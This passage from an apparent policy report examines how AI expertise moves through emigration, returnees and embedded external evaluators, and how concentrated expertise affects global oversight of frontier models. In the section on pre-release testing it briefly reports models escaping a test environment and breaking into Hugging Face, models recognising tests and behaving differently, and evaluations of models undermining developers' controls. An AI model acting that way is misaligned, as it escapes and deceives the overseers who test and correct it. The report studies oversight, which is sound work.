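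If a patent's inventors had no Indian connection, there was a 49% chance that it was a real citation. The chance was 88.5% if an inventor lived in India, and 55.6% if the inventors lived elsewhere and at least one had an Indian surname. Relative to the 49%, living in India carried a premium of 81% and belonging to the diaspora a premium of 14%. In the study's model, the probability that knowledge reaches an Indian inventor from somebody else is:

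- f from a foreigner
- f × (1 + c) from another inventor in India
- f × (1 + d) from a member of the diaspora

An inventor's emigration can increase the remaining inventors' access to knowledge only if d is greater than c. With d at 0.14 and c at 0.81, each departure reduced that access, and India also lost the emigrant's own work. The model leaves out brain gain, so it can't show whether emigration was bad for India overall.

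The picture changes for India's most important inventions, as measured by how often later patents cited them:

| Indian patents | Number | Premium for inventors in India | Premium for the diaspora |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 793 | 81% | 14% |
| Most cited 12% | 94 | 65% | 47% |
| Most cited 7% | 59 | 52% | 103% |
| Most cited 5% | 38 | 35% | 102% |

Diaspora contacts seem to matter a lot for the best work, and a few very good inventions may account for much of the value of all patents. The last two rows are weak evidence, though, because in both, every diaspora patent in the sample was a real citation rather than a control. This gives the highest premium the method can produce, and it probably means that there were only a few such patents.

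When Agrawal and colleagues also split the sample by technology, they found that living in India carried a premium of only about 12% in computing and communications, the field closest to AI. That is too small to distinguish from chance. Indian software workers may already have been learning from people around the world. The result rests on 105 patents, all from 2000 or earlier, so it is suggestive at most.

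### Patents in Europe

European data are more favourable to emigration. *Knowledge Remittances* (Fackler, Giesing and Laurentsyeva, 2018) combines patent and labour survey data from 32 countries. Like *Firms Left Behind*, it isolates the effect of emigration using the different dates on which European countries opened their labour markets. When the number of emigrants rose by 1%, patent applications in their home countries rose by 0.64% over the next two years. ITIF (2019), an American think tank, converts this into about six additional patents for every 100 skilled emigrants.

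To test whether knowledge was coming back, Fackler and colleagues looked at which countries the new patents cited. A 1% rise in emigrants to a country was associated with a 0.59% rise in citations of that country's patents. For example, Polish engineers used more German technology after their colleagues moved to Germany.

The surveys recorded an emigrant's region of origin but not the country, so the study could not distinguish a Pole from a Hungarian. It also had to assume that people worked in the same industry before and after they moved. It could not identify those who later went home, so some of the benefit may have come from returnees. The working paper concluded that emigration narrowed the gap in patenting between richer and poorer countries, but the abstract of the published version says only that emigration did not widen it.

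Several differences could explain why Europe gained when India apparently lost. One study measured what Indian inventors could learn, while the other counted everything European industries patented. Emigrants within Europe can also visit home easily; a Pole working in Munich can return to her old workplace for a weekend. And India's economy was fairly closed for much of the period, which Agrawal and colleagues think limits what a diaspora can do.

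More patents don't necessarily mean higher productivity either. Giesing and Laurentsyeva, who worked with a third researcher on the European result, also found that eastern European companies became less productive when graduates left. Research departments could plausibly benefit from former colleagues' advice while factories lack the engineers who emigrated.

### When emigration breaks a connection

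Batista and colleagues review a study which found that cross-border collaboration fell in the countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards. The researchers who moved west were those who already had foreign contacts, so their home countries probably lost those links when they left. For example, if a Czech physicist writes papers with a colleague in Vienna and then takes a job there, their collaboration is no longer cross-border. Her old department keeps the link only if she continues to work with someone in the department.

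Free movement did not produce an obvious surge in collaboration across Europe as a whole. *Is Europe Evolving Toward an Integrated Research Area?* (2013) found that since 2003 cross-border research ties had grown no faster in Europe than in other OECD countries, despite the EU's spending on them. By contrast, Batista and colleagues report that Chinese scholars who had moved internationally had 7.3% more collaborators than those who had not.

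Emigrants also differ in whom they help. A survey of top academic achievers from Ghana, New Zealand, Tonga, Micronesia and Papua New Guinea found that they very rarely helped companies at home make trade deals, acquire knowledge or raise money. This was equally true of those who had never left, so emigration was not the cause. IT workers from India, China, Israel and Taiwan, however, gave their home industries money, knowledge and introductions. An alignment researcher could resemble either group. If she works on theory at a university, she will probably share what she knows with other researchers rather than with the companies or ministries that deploy AI.

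The recipient's resources matter as much as the emigrant's knowledge. A researcher in Nairobi who hears about a new way to detect deception in a model needs time, a computer and a suitable model to try it. Remote contact can't supply any of these unless the emigrant also provides money or access.

### Going home

Someone who returns can show people how to do the work, which is hard to do by email. But people who return may differ from those who stay abroad, and comparing the two groups would mix up the effect of returning with the effects of whatever made them return.

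Kahn and MacGarvie (2016) got around this in *Do return requirements increase international knowledge diffusion?* by studying the Fulbright programme, which pays for foreigners to study in the United States. Its visa requires them to spend two years at home before they can apply to settle in America. They matched 249 Fulbright fellows who took American doctorates in science or engineering with 249 foreign students who were free to stay. Each pair had graduated from the same doctoral programme, where possible in the same year and under the same supervisor.

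Batista and colleagues summarise the result as 90% more citations at home for the returning fellows, but the study's own findings are narrower. In the 2013 draft, an average article by a fellow received 113% more citations from the home country than one by a control, but the fellows' articles together received no more than the controls' did. Fellows from poor countries published less after their studies than their controls, but each of their articles received more than three times as many citations from home, which outweighed the lower output. Fellows from rich countries showed no consistent difference. The published version reports the gain only for countries with a weak science base.

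Most of this gain came from living in the home country. The returnees also began to cite more research from home, which suggests that they chose topics of local interest. They kept up with American work for about nine years, after which there were some signs of decline. The sample includes no fellows from China or India, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to what returnees contribute in those countries.

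A citation still doesn't show that anyone at home became more capable. *Return on Returns* (Fry and Ganguli, 2023) measures this by studying the colleagues of researchers who went home after training in the United States. Since 1988 the US National Institutes of Health has paid universities about $500,000 a year each to train researchers from countries with AIDS epidemics. The programme encourages trainees to return through return agreements, visa restrictions and money for restarting at home, and a 2002 survey found that over 80% had gone back. Of 426 Africans who took long courses, 244 later published research from their own countries.

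The study compared 2,519 scientists at institutions that a trainee had joined with 33,016 similar scientists at African institutions without one. All of them already worked on neglected tropical diseases. After a trainee arrived, the trainee's colleagues published more papers, especially on HIV and with foreign co-authors, and won more grants. Policy documents on HIV and those from the World Health Organization also cited their work more often.

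The number of papers colleagues wrote without the returnee grew about as much as the number they wrote with the returnee. Fry and Ganguli infer that returnees mostly introduced people to each other and did not just add colleagues to their own projects. They estimate that the programme cost $9,195 per additional paper by a local scientist, compared with an estimate of $1.7 million for American grants. Much of the difference is because American scientists who miss one grant can usually find another.

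Caroline Fry's *Bridging the Gap* examines the same programme and reports the 12% rise in publications by returnees' colleagues that Batista et al. quote. The benefit went to scientists who had no ties to leading foreign institutions. Fry and Ganguli describe a similar pattern in China, where the colleagues of returning scholars published more with foreign co-authors, but only at lower-ranked institutions, since scholars at the top ones already knew the people a returnee could introduce.

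If this carries over to alignment, one returnee from a London testing team would help a university with no contacts in the field much more than she would help Tsinghua. But she would need colleagues to introduce to her contacts. The African study excluded 65 of its 244 returnees because nobody at their institutions was publishing in a related area. In a country with no other evaluators, a returnee has to build a group before it can benefit from her contacts.

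Returnees can also find it surprisingly difficult to pass on what they learned, according to Chazen Global Insights' *Reversing the Brain Drain* (2013), which summarises research by Dan Wang of Columbia University. Colleagues may dislike a newcomer who keeps explaining how things worked in California, and some of her advice will be wrong for an office with a tenth of the budget. Social conditions matter too. *Migration and Global Network Formation* finds that women scientists who migrate are more likely to share their foreign contacts with colleagues at home if both countries have high gender parity.

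### Offices and projects in two places

Companies can connect two places without relying on friendships. Staff at a branch office have access to the company's internal documents, software and meetings, and have someone to ask when the documents are unclear.

Immigrants influence where these branches go. Foley and Kerr found in *Ethnic Innovation and US Multinational Firm Activity* that when inventors of one ethnicity do more of an American company's inventing, the company shifts more of its foreign activity to their native countries. It also seems to need local joint-venture partners less, presumably because its own staff know the country. Kerr and Kerr add that patents with inventors both inside and outside the United States are common when a company is starting research in a new region. These mixed teams let experienced people work with the new recruits from the beginning.

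Some of the knowledge that seems to come through the diaspora may instead be moving within multinational companies. Agrawal and colleagues found that inventors at multinationals in India were especially likely to cite emigrants who worked for the same company in other countries. After accounting for these citations, they could not distinguish the remaining diaspora effect from zero.

Returnees can also pass on knowledge through the local branches of foreign companies. A large American company in India assigned employees to managers without regard to the employees' qualities. Batista and colleagues report that employees under managers who had returned from abroad filed more US patents. Returnees from the H-1B visa programme also helped move software production to India.

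Knowledge gained in a company's foreign branch stays within the company. If a frontier laboratory opened a safety team in Bangalore, its members would learn to test unreleased models, and India would have more people with that skill. The Indian government would not gain any ability to test those models, though it might later if some of the staff left for a university or a public institute. A publicly funded project, such as the one that trained the African HIV researchers, passes on less proprietary knowledge but can share what it teaches with anyone.

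### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin is the best-known returnee in AI. He graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and then did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. He finished in 2019, about two years faster than usual. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that he had interned at Google and Meta, that Apple wanted to hire him, and that he could have had postdoctoral posts at Stanford or MIT. He returned to China instead. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled him saying that he would always regret not trying to start a company.

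That company, Moonshot AI, was founded in 2023 and has raised more than $1 billion. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a model that ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sheehan and Zhuang say Yang returned in 2023, but The Straits Times reports that he went home straight after his doctorate.

Yang took home research skills, a reputation and a set of influential co-authors. It is impossible to say how much these contributed to Moonshot's success. He was evidently an exceptional student before he left Tsinghua, and DeepSeek got close to the frontier even though more than half its staff had no recorded experience abroad. Knowledge has since also flowed from China to the United States, where many start-ups now build on Kimi and other open-weight Chinese models.

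Of the 100 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's 2019 group, 87 stayed in America and ten, including Yang, went back to China. Two of the ten founded start-ups, two took leading positions at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities. The professors may matter more in the long run, because each can train doctoral students for decades. But the fact that these ten did well doesn't show that returning causes success, and top Chinese universities already had plenty of foreign contacts.

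### Whether alignment knowledge travels the same way

People like Yang automatically bring some alignment knowledge with them, because anyone who has learned to build a good chatbot has learned some alignment. A company that wants to sell a chatbot has to make it follow instructions and refuse at least some harmful requests, and customers complain when it fails to do so.

They are much less likely to notice whether anyone has tested the model for deception or for skill at cyberattacks. A returnee who can run such tests can't easily raise $1 billion to do so. She needs a public institute, university or charity to pay her, or an AI company that wants her to work on safety. If none of these exists at home, she will probably build products instead.

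A company that publishes a way to make models more honest helps its competitors less than one that publishes a way to make models cheaper to train, so laboratories have less reason to hide many alignment methods. Free tools such as Britain's Inspect can also spread without anyone moving between countries.

Yang's counterparts in safety would be people who learned the field abroad and then built a group at home. They might run organisations like the ILINA Program in Kenya, AI Safety South Africa or Concordia AI in China. Going by the African HIV results, foreign training and contacts would help most in Kenya and South Africa, where a founder could introduce students to supervisors they could not otherwise meet. They would help less in China, where many researchers at large universities already publish on safety. In all three countries, a founder with this training and these contacts would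 still have to negotiate access to unreleased models.

Three organisations can't show how common this is. Without a census of alignment researchers, nobody knows how many have returned. Founders are also easier to remember than people who came home and left the field.

Counting papers co-written by people in different countries would be a more systematic measure, but ETO's country totals for safety research don't separate these papers out. Some cross-border efforts exist, such as the Singapore Consensus, though people learn less about testing models by agreeing on research priorities than by running an experiment together.

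Co-authorship counts would need careful interpretation even with good data. If a researcher in Warsaw works with a team in London and then joins it, the number of cross-border safety papers falls, as it did in the new EU states, although she knows as much as before. The number could also rise because a famous laboratory adds foreign names to its papers. It would help to know whether the people at home later published by themselves, which Fry and Ganguli checked in Africa.

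### Secrecy inside laboratories

Nearly all the evidence on diasporas comes from patents and papers, which are public. Frontier laboratories keep much of what they know private, so an emigrant at one of them probably passes back less knowledge than these studies suggest.

Secrecy affects remote contact most. An employee can discuss a published method with a friend in Lagos, but she can't describe how an unreleased model behaved in last week's tests. Her employer may release the results months later. Kerr found that ethnic networks help most when an invention is new, which is when a laboratory is least willing to let its staff talk.

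Researchers who return home can still legally teach others how to design a test and when to distrust a score, because confidentiality agreements cover only particular facts about particular models. But they lose access to the models on the day they leave, and their experience with those models becomes less useful with each new release.

Secrecy also slows the spread of capability knowledge, but outsiders can use a rival's product, see that something is possible and work out how to do it. They can't tell from using a chatbot which dangerous behaviours its developer found and removed, or which tests the developer never ran. Open-weight models help because anyone can rerun the tests, although only on the version the company chose to release.

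Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help criminals as well as other testers, and so would details of evaluations involving biological weapons. Governments can share such results with trusted institutes abroad, but an individual emigrant can't pass them to a former classmate. Formal projects between institutions may be the only way to share knowledge of the most sensitive tests.

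### Visas and travel

Tacit knowledge depends on people spending time together, which governments can make difficult. Sheehan and Zhuang report that since 2018 the US government has restricted some student visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Visa renewals took so long that students did not know whether they could finish their degrees. Several Chinese researchers said that customs officers had confiscated and searched their own or their colleagues' devices. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

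These restrictions discourage short trips, because a researcher who isn't sure of getting back into the United States has a strong reason not to visit Beijing for a month. Flights between the United States and China were also still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025. A determined person can still move home for good. Researchers who would otherwise go back and forth may therefore have to choose between staying and leaving, and those who leave will find it harder to keep up with former colleagues.

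War can do more damage. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) cites early evidence that international research collaboration with Russia declined after the invasion of Ukraine. It also notes that scientists who have moved abroad can connect their old and new countries. Emigrants may become more valuable for this as official contacts disappear, but they also attract more suspicion. A Chinese safety researcher in California who calls a friend in Beijing to compare test results may help both countries and still have good reason to worry that the call will look suspicious.

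Returnees who can't travel keep their knowledge for a while. The Fulbright fellows were still using American research about nine years after their doctorates, but they could read it in journals. A returning evaluator who relies on visits and private conversations to learn about new models could fall behind within a year.

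## Whether concentrated expertise helps or hinders global oversight

Emigrants can tell their home countries very little about unreleased models, so most countries depend on checks that a small number of people carry out in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Those checks protect people elsewhere only if the evaluators examine models properly and report what they find, and somebody acts on the findings.

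Expertise can be concentrated in companies or in countries, and the effects differ. If only developers' own staff understood frontier models, every government, including the American one, would lack that understanding. If independent experts understood the models just as well but all lived in California, American officials could consult them easily, while other governments would need American cooperation. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for METR, the non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, takes expertise out of a company but not out of the country. A laboratory that opens an office in Bangalore takes expertise abroad but keeps it within the company.

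### Examining models before release

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally long before selling them, and some risks depend on how well a company monitors this use, which testing the model alone can't reveal. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

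Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Apollo has an interest in this idea, since it wants to do the work. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, because an evaluator who first sees a model a week before release can't find out what the model did three months earlier.

Anthropic began such an arrangement in October 2026 with six METR employees, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*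 announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Main location | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Berkeley | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and safety practices |
| METR | Berkeley | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results |
| Apollo Research | London | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls |
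| Transluce | United States | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | San Francisco | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training |

All of these evaluators are small, and all are American or British. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. By the 2025 count of safety organisations, six people would be about a third of Apollo's technical staff or a fifth of METR's. While they are inside a laboratory, they can't help a new institute in another country.

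METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this kind of access can reveal information that public reports omit. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could also read a private version, in which the company was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which readers of the public report alone could not have known. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

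METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement because an outside team had seen the private evidence.

OpenAI offers its evaluators less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests and records. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale,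 said that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Whether evaluators learn more together

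A few evaluators who each have access to several companies can make comparisons that many isolated teams could not. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. Competitors would be unlikely to share this material with each other. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering them all, and it plans to repeat the exercise.

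This benefit comes from one team having access to several companies, so evaluators in Singapore could do the same work as a team in Berkeley if the companies gave them the same access. Living near other specialists probably helps too, but only modestly if Moretti's results for inventors also apply to evaluators.

Concentrated expertise can also help other countries set up their own oversight. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, often with British help. A country with three evaluators could not have given that help while keeping up its own testing. Still, the new bodies won't be able to judge frontier models independently unless they also get access to them.

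Specialists who train together may also overlook the same things. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

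A simple calculation shows why shared blind spots matter. Suppose every team overlooks the same share s of serious flaws, and each team independently misses any other flaw with probability q. The share of flaws that all n teams miss is:

s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

If s is 10% and q is 11%, a single team misses about 20% of flaws. Three teams together still miss 10.1%, and adding a fourth of the same kind reduces this only to 10.0%. If the teams' mistakes were independent, three of them would miss just 0.8%. If the fourth team instead misses 40% of flaws, but independently of the other three, the share that all four miss falls to about 4%. A weaker team with different habits can therefore reduce missed flaws more than another excellent team from the same circle.

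Nobody seems to have measured s for AI evaluators. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the warning threshold shows that social ties don't always produce agreement, but both organisations already thought that AI-assisted research was worth measuring. Their public disagreements can't reveal a shared blind spot, because it would concern something neither had thought to check. A team in another country might notice it, but if its members had all trained in Berkeley, the team would probably bring less variety than its location suggests.

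### What evaluators can publish

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can redact METR's reports but can't veto them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

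Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to rivals, and a faster race would leave evaluators everywhere with less time. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be most useful when evidence is ambiguous, and an expert in Seoul or São Paulo can't give one without seeing the data.

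OpenAI's terms also bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the chance to examine such models is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, although Transluce may state publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. The unredacted version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms that Transluce published don't provide for sharing it with any government.

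Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, its evaluators can't publish something an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a result is unfavourable. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work.

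A regulator in Nairobi will therefore get the same public reports as anyone else. That is more than regulators had before, and METR's conclusion about the warning threshold is useful without the underlying data. But she has to trust that conclusion. She can't check the calculation, ask for a test that matters more to Kenya, or find out what the redacted pages contained unless the company agrees.

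### Whether evaluators can afford to criticise

Evaluators who depend on companies for access have a reason to avoid offending them. In its pilot with Transluce, OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get more access. Transluce intends to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But if OpenAI denied it further access next year, Transluce could offer the public little more than a complaint.

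Money seems to be a smaller problem for these non-profits. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though the company pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could survive losing any one company's cooperation, but it would still need access to do much of its work.

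Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine for future jobs, because these companies are the employers most likely to want them. An evaluator who hopes to join one might soften a report without any pressure from the company. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could reduce this risk. A company might even want to buy the whole organisation an evaluator works for. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

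METR's record is the best evidence against the charge of dependence. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly said that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later.

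This is only one case, however, and a company can tolerate an objection to its survey methods more easily than a report that would delay a profitable model. METR's later finding was also fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, since both agreed that the risk was low. The arrangement has not yet been tested by a public finding that a model is too dangerous to release.

Evaluators in other countries would not automatically be more independent, since they would need the same companies' permission to see unreleased models. A legal right of access or a source of expertise outside the companies would help. Either the American government or a foreign one could provide both.

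### Who can act on a finding

If an evaluator in London finds a dangerous flaw before release and the developer fixes it, users everywhere benefit, including those in Kenya, even if Kenya never tested the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. It would also be wasteful, and probably unsafe, for 190 governments each to run the same test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

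A small group can also respond faster. If every pair of testing bodies needed its own agreement on sharing results, 5 bodies would need 10 agreements and 50 would need 1,225. During an incident like the Hugging Face attack, a few companies and institutes that know each other could share findings the same day. But a small group can make decisions without consulting the people who will use the model, and its speed doesn't help if the developer declines to act.

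Embedded evaluators have no power to make a company act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank supervisor works for a body that can penalise the bank, while METR can only inform the public and hope somebody responds. Informing the public sometimes works. NPR reports that after METR's November report, some people in the field called for new regulation of AI systems that build their successors. American legislators are best placed to answer such calls, because the leading companies are in their country.

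Britain's institute has a similar weakness because it relies on voluntary access. Parliament could give it legal power to demand access to models. An American company might then comply to keep selling in Britain, or it might release its models there later than elsewhere.

### Whether the EU can use its powers

The EU has had that legal power since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out the main provisions of its AI Act for general-purpose models:

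- Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and, where necessary, require access.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to take corrective measures.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion. These powers affect American companies because they want to sell in Europe, so a small country with the same law would have much less influence.

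*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Britain's institute has about three times as many in technical jobs alone. Some of the 36 presumably handle legal and administrative work, so fewer could run a test like the 32-step network attack. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). AI Founders, a Czech site, expects officials to respond mainly to complaints until then.

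With a team that small, the EU can probably examine one or two models closely, but not every important release. It may not need to examine them all, because companies that don't know which model the Commission will pick have a reason to prepare each one properly. This only works if officials can recognise a misleading answer, which takes experience with frontier models.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, without hiring them permanently. But most experts with recent experience of frontier models are in London or the Bay Area, and some work for the companies they would have to investigate. European universities have many researchers who could learn to run these evaluations, although a team formed only after an incident will be slow.

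Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The attack happened before the EU's new powers took effect, but a right to demand information is of little use to officials who don't know what to ask for. The EU has reportedly since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. It could give EU officials some of what company employees know without requiring those employees to move to Brussels.

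Most AI harms in Europe will involve companies and public bodies that use AI, rather than the firms that build frontier models. National regulators have to do much of the work of overseeing these users. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single contact point, a delay that more frontier evaluators in Brussels would not fix.

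### How one government can interrupt access

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers, which shows how quickly national concentration can become a problem. The aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan reports that a senior official justified the request to Politico by saying that the developers were "American companies".

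On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Britain's institute would not get the new models to test. The institute could presumably still use the public versions, but it lost the chance to find a serious flaw before they were released.

The institute's years of cooperation with the laboratories didn't protect it from the interruption, which came from the laboratories' government. A testing body in Berkeley could probably have carried on, because it would not have been a foreign partner. Embedding more evaluators in companies therefore can't replace capacity in other countries, however good the terms are.

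*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the US administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that earlier in the year the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

Such a block could also affect immigrants. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign worker inside the United States as an export, though they exempt permanent residents. If officials applied the same principle to AI models, an Indian evaluator on a temporary visa could lose access while her American colleague kept it. American AI research depends heavily on immigrants, so a strict rule could weaken American evaluation as well. It would also hamper London-based Apollo, whose work at OpenAI depends on access to unreleased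 models.

The administration dropped its request after 17 days, so the interruption did limited damage. Two days before news of the reversal, its AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. American control could therefore give everyone better information about incidents if officials share the reports, but other governments still can't count on getting them.

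Security is a good reason to limit who holds unreleased models. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If each organisation with access had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 5 organisations and 64% with 50.

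But companies can give outside evaluators access without sending out copies of their models. METR's staff work on Anthropic's premises and equipment, and OpenAI provides devices for Transluce. The companies could let visiting evaluators from Japan or Kenya work in the same way, which would add people to vet but few new places from which a model could leak. The evaluators' governments would learn something about frontier testing, although the US government could still send the visitors home.

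### Who decides what to test for

At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026, several governments objected to how few countries shape AI safety. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that a Pakistani delegate said a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister argued that concentrating AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about its risks.

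Orembo, who works at the research organisation Research ICT Africa and advises on Kenya's AI policy, separates the risks of a model from the risks of its deployment. Model risks include deception and help with cyberattacks. Deployment risks arise when a particular institution uses a system on particular people. A credit-scoring system might deny loans to informal workers, or an automated welfare office might offer no way to appeal. A model that passed every frontier test could still cause this kind of harm, and so could one that fails in a language nobody tested.

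Safety institutes concentrate on model risks, and few countries from the Global South belong to their networks. Orembo notes that Kenya takes part but lacks the technical capacity to test imported frontier models. She also thinks countries outside the networks are missing an opportunity, so member countries are not responsible for all of the exclusion.

The complaint about who writes the standards is convincing, but it doesn't follow that the existing tests are a mistake. A model that helps criminals break into hospital computers also threatens Kenya, perhaps more so if its hospitals have weaker defences. Kenyan officials may be glad that someone else is paying to test for this. But the people who choose the tests mostly live in countries where courts, data regulators and journalists can deal with many deployment harms, so they have less reason to look for those harms.

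Moving frontier evaluators to Africa would only partly correct this. A red-teamer who transfers from London to Nairobi knows how to get past a model's safeguards, but may know nothing about informal lending. Local researchers who understand the lending could study many deployment harms using models already on the market, so they don't need the unreleased versions that companies guard closely. Governments can therefore build useful capacity to study these harms even if frontier expertise stays where it is.

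*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could give more governments a say in what evaluators look for. But those governments would still have little influence over frontier models, because the United States opposes international regulation of AI and many of the models the body would most want to examine are American.

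## What a country needs to evaluate AI systems itself

A country that doesn't want to depend entirely on evaluators in London and the San Francisco Bay Area can start with tests that don't require an AI company's permission. A small local team can test whether a health ministry's chatbot gives safe answers in Swahili. The country also needs security specialists and more computing power to test whether a downloadable model could break into a hospital's network. Testing a model that OpenAI hasn't released requires OpenAI's cooperation or a law that compels it.

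The table compares what these tasks require. The numbers of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, come from *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's February 2026 brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI. The brief draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The staff numbers are rough estimates based on existing teams, such as the six METR employees at Anthropic and the 100 or more technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute.

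| | A product in local use | Dangerous abilities of an open-weight model | An unreleased frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | An engineer who knows some statistics, plus translators and graders for each language | Several machine-learning engineers, plus specialists in each danger, such as cyberattacks or biology | People with experience of frontier models: about six for a narrow question, 100 or more for a broad programme |
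| Model access | The public version, or the buyer's own | A download | The developer's agreement, ideally including a version without safeguards |
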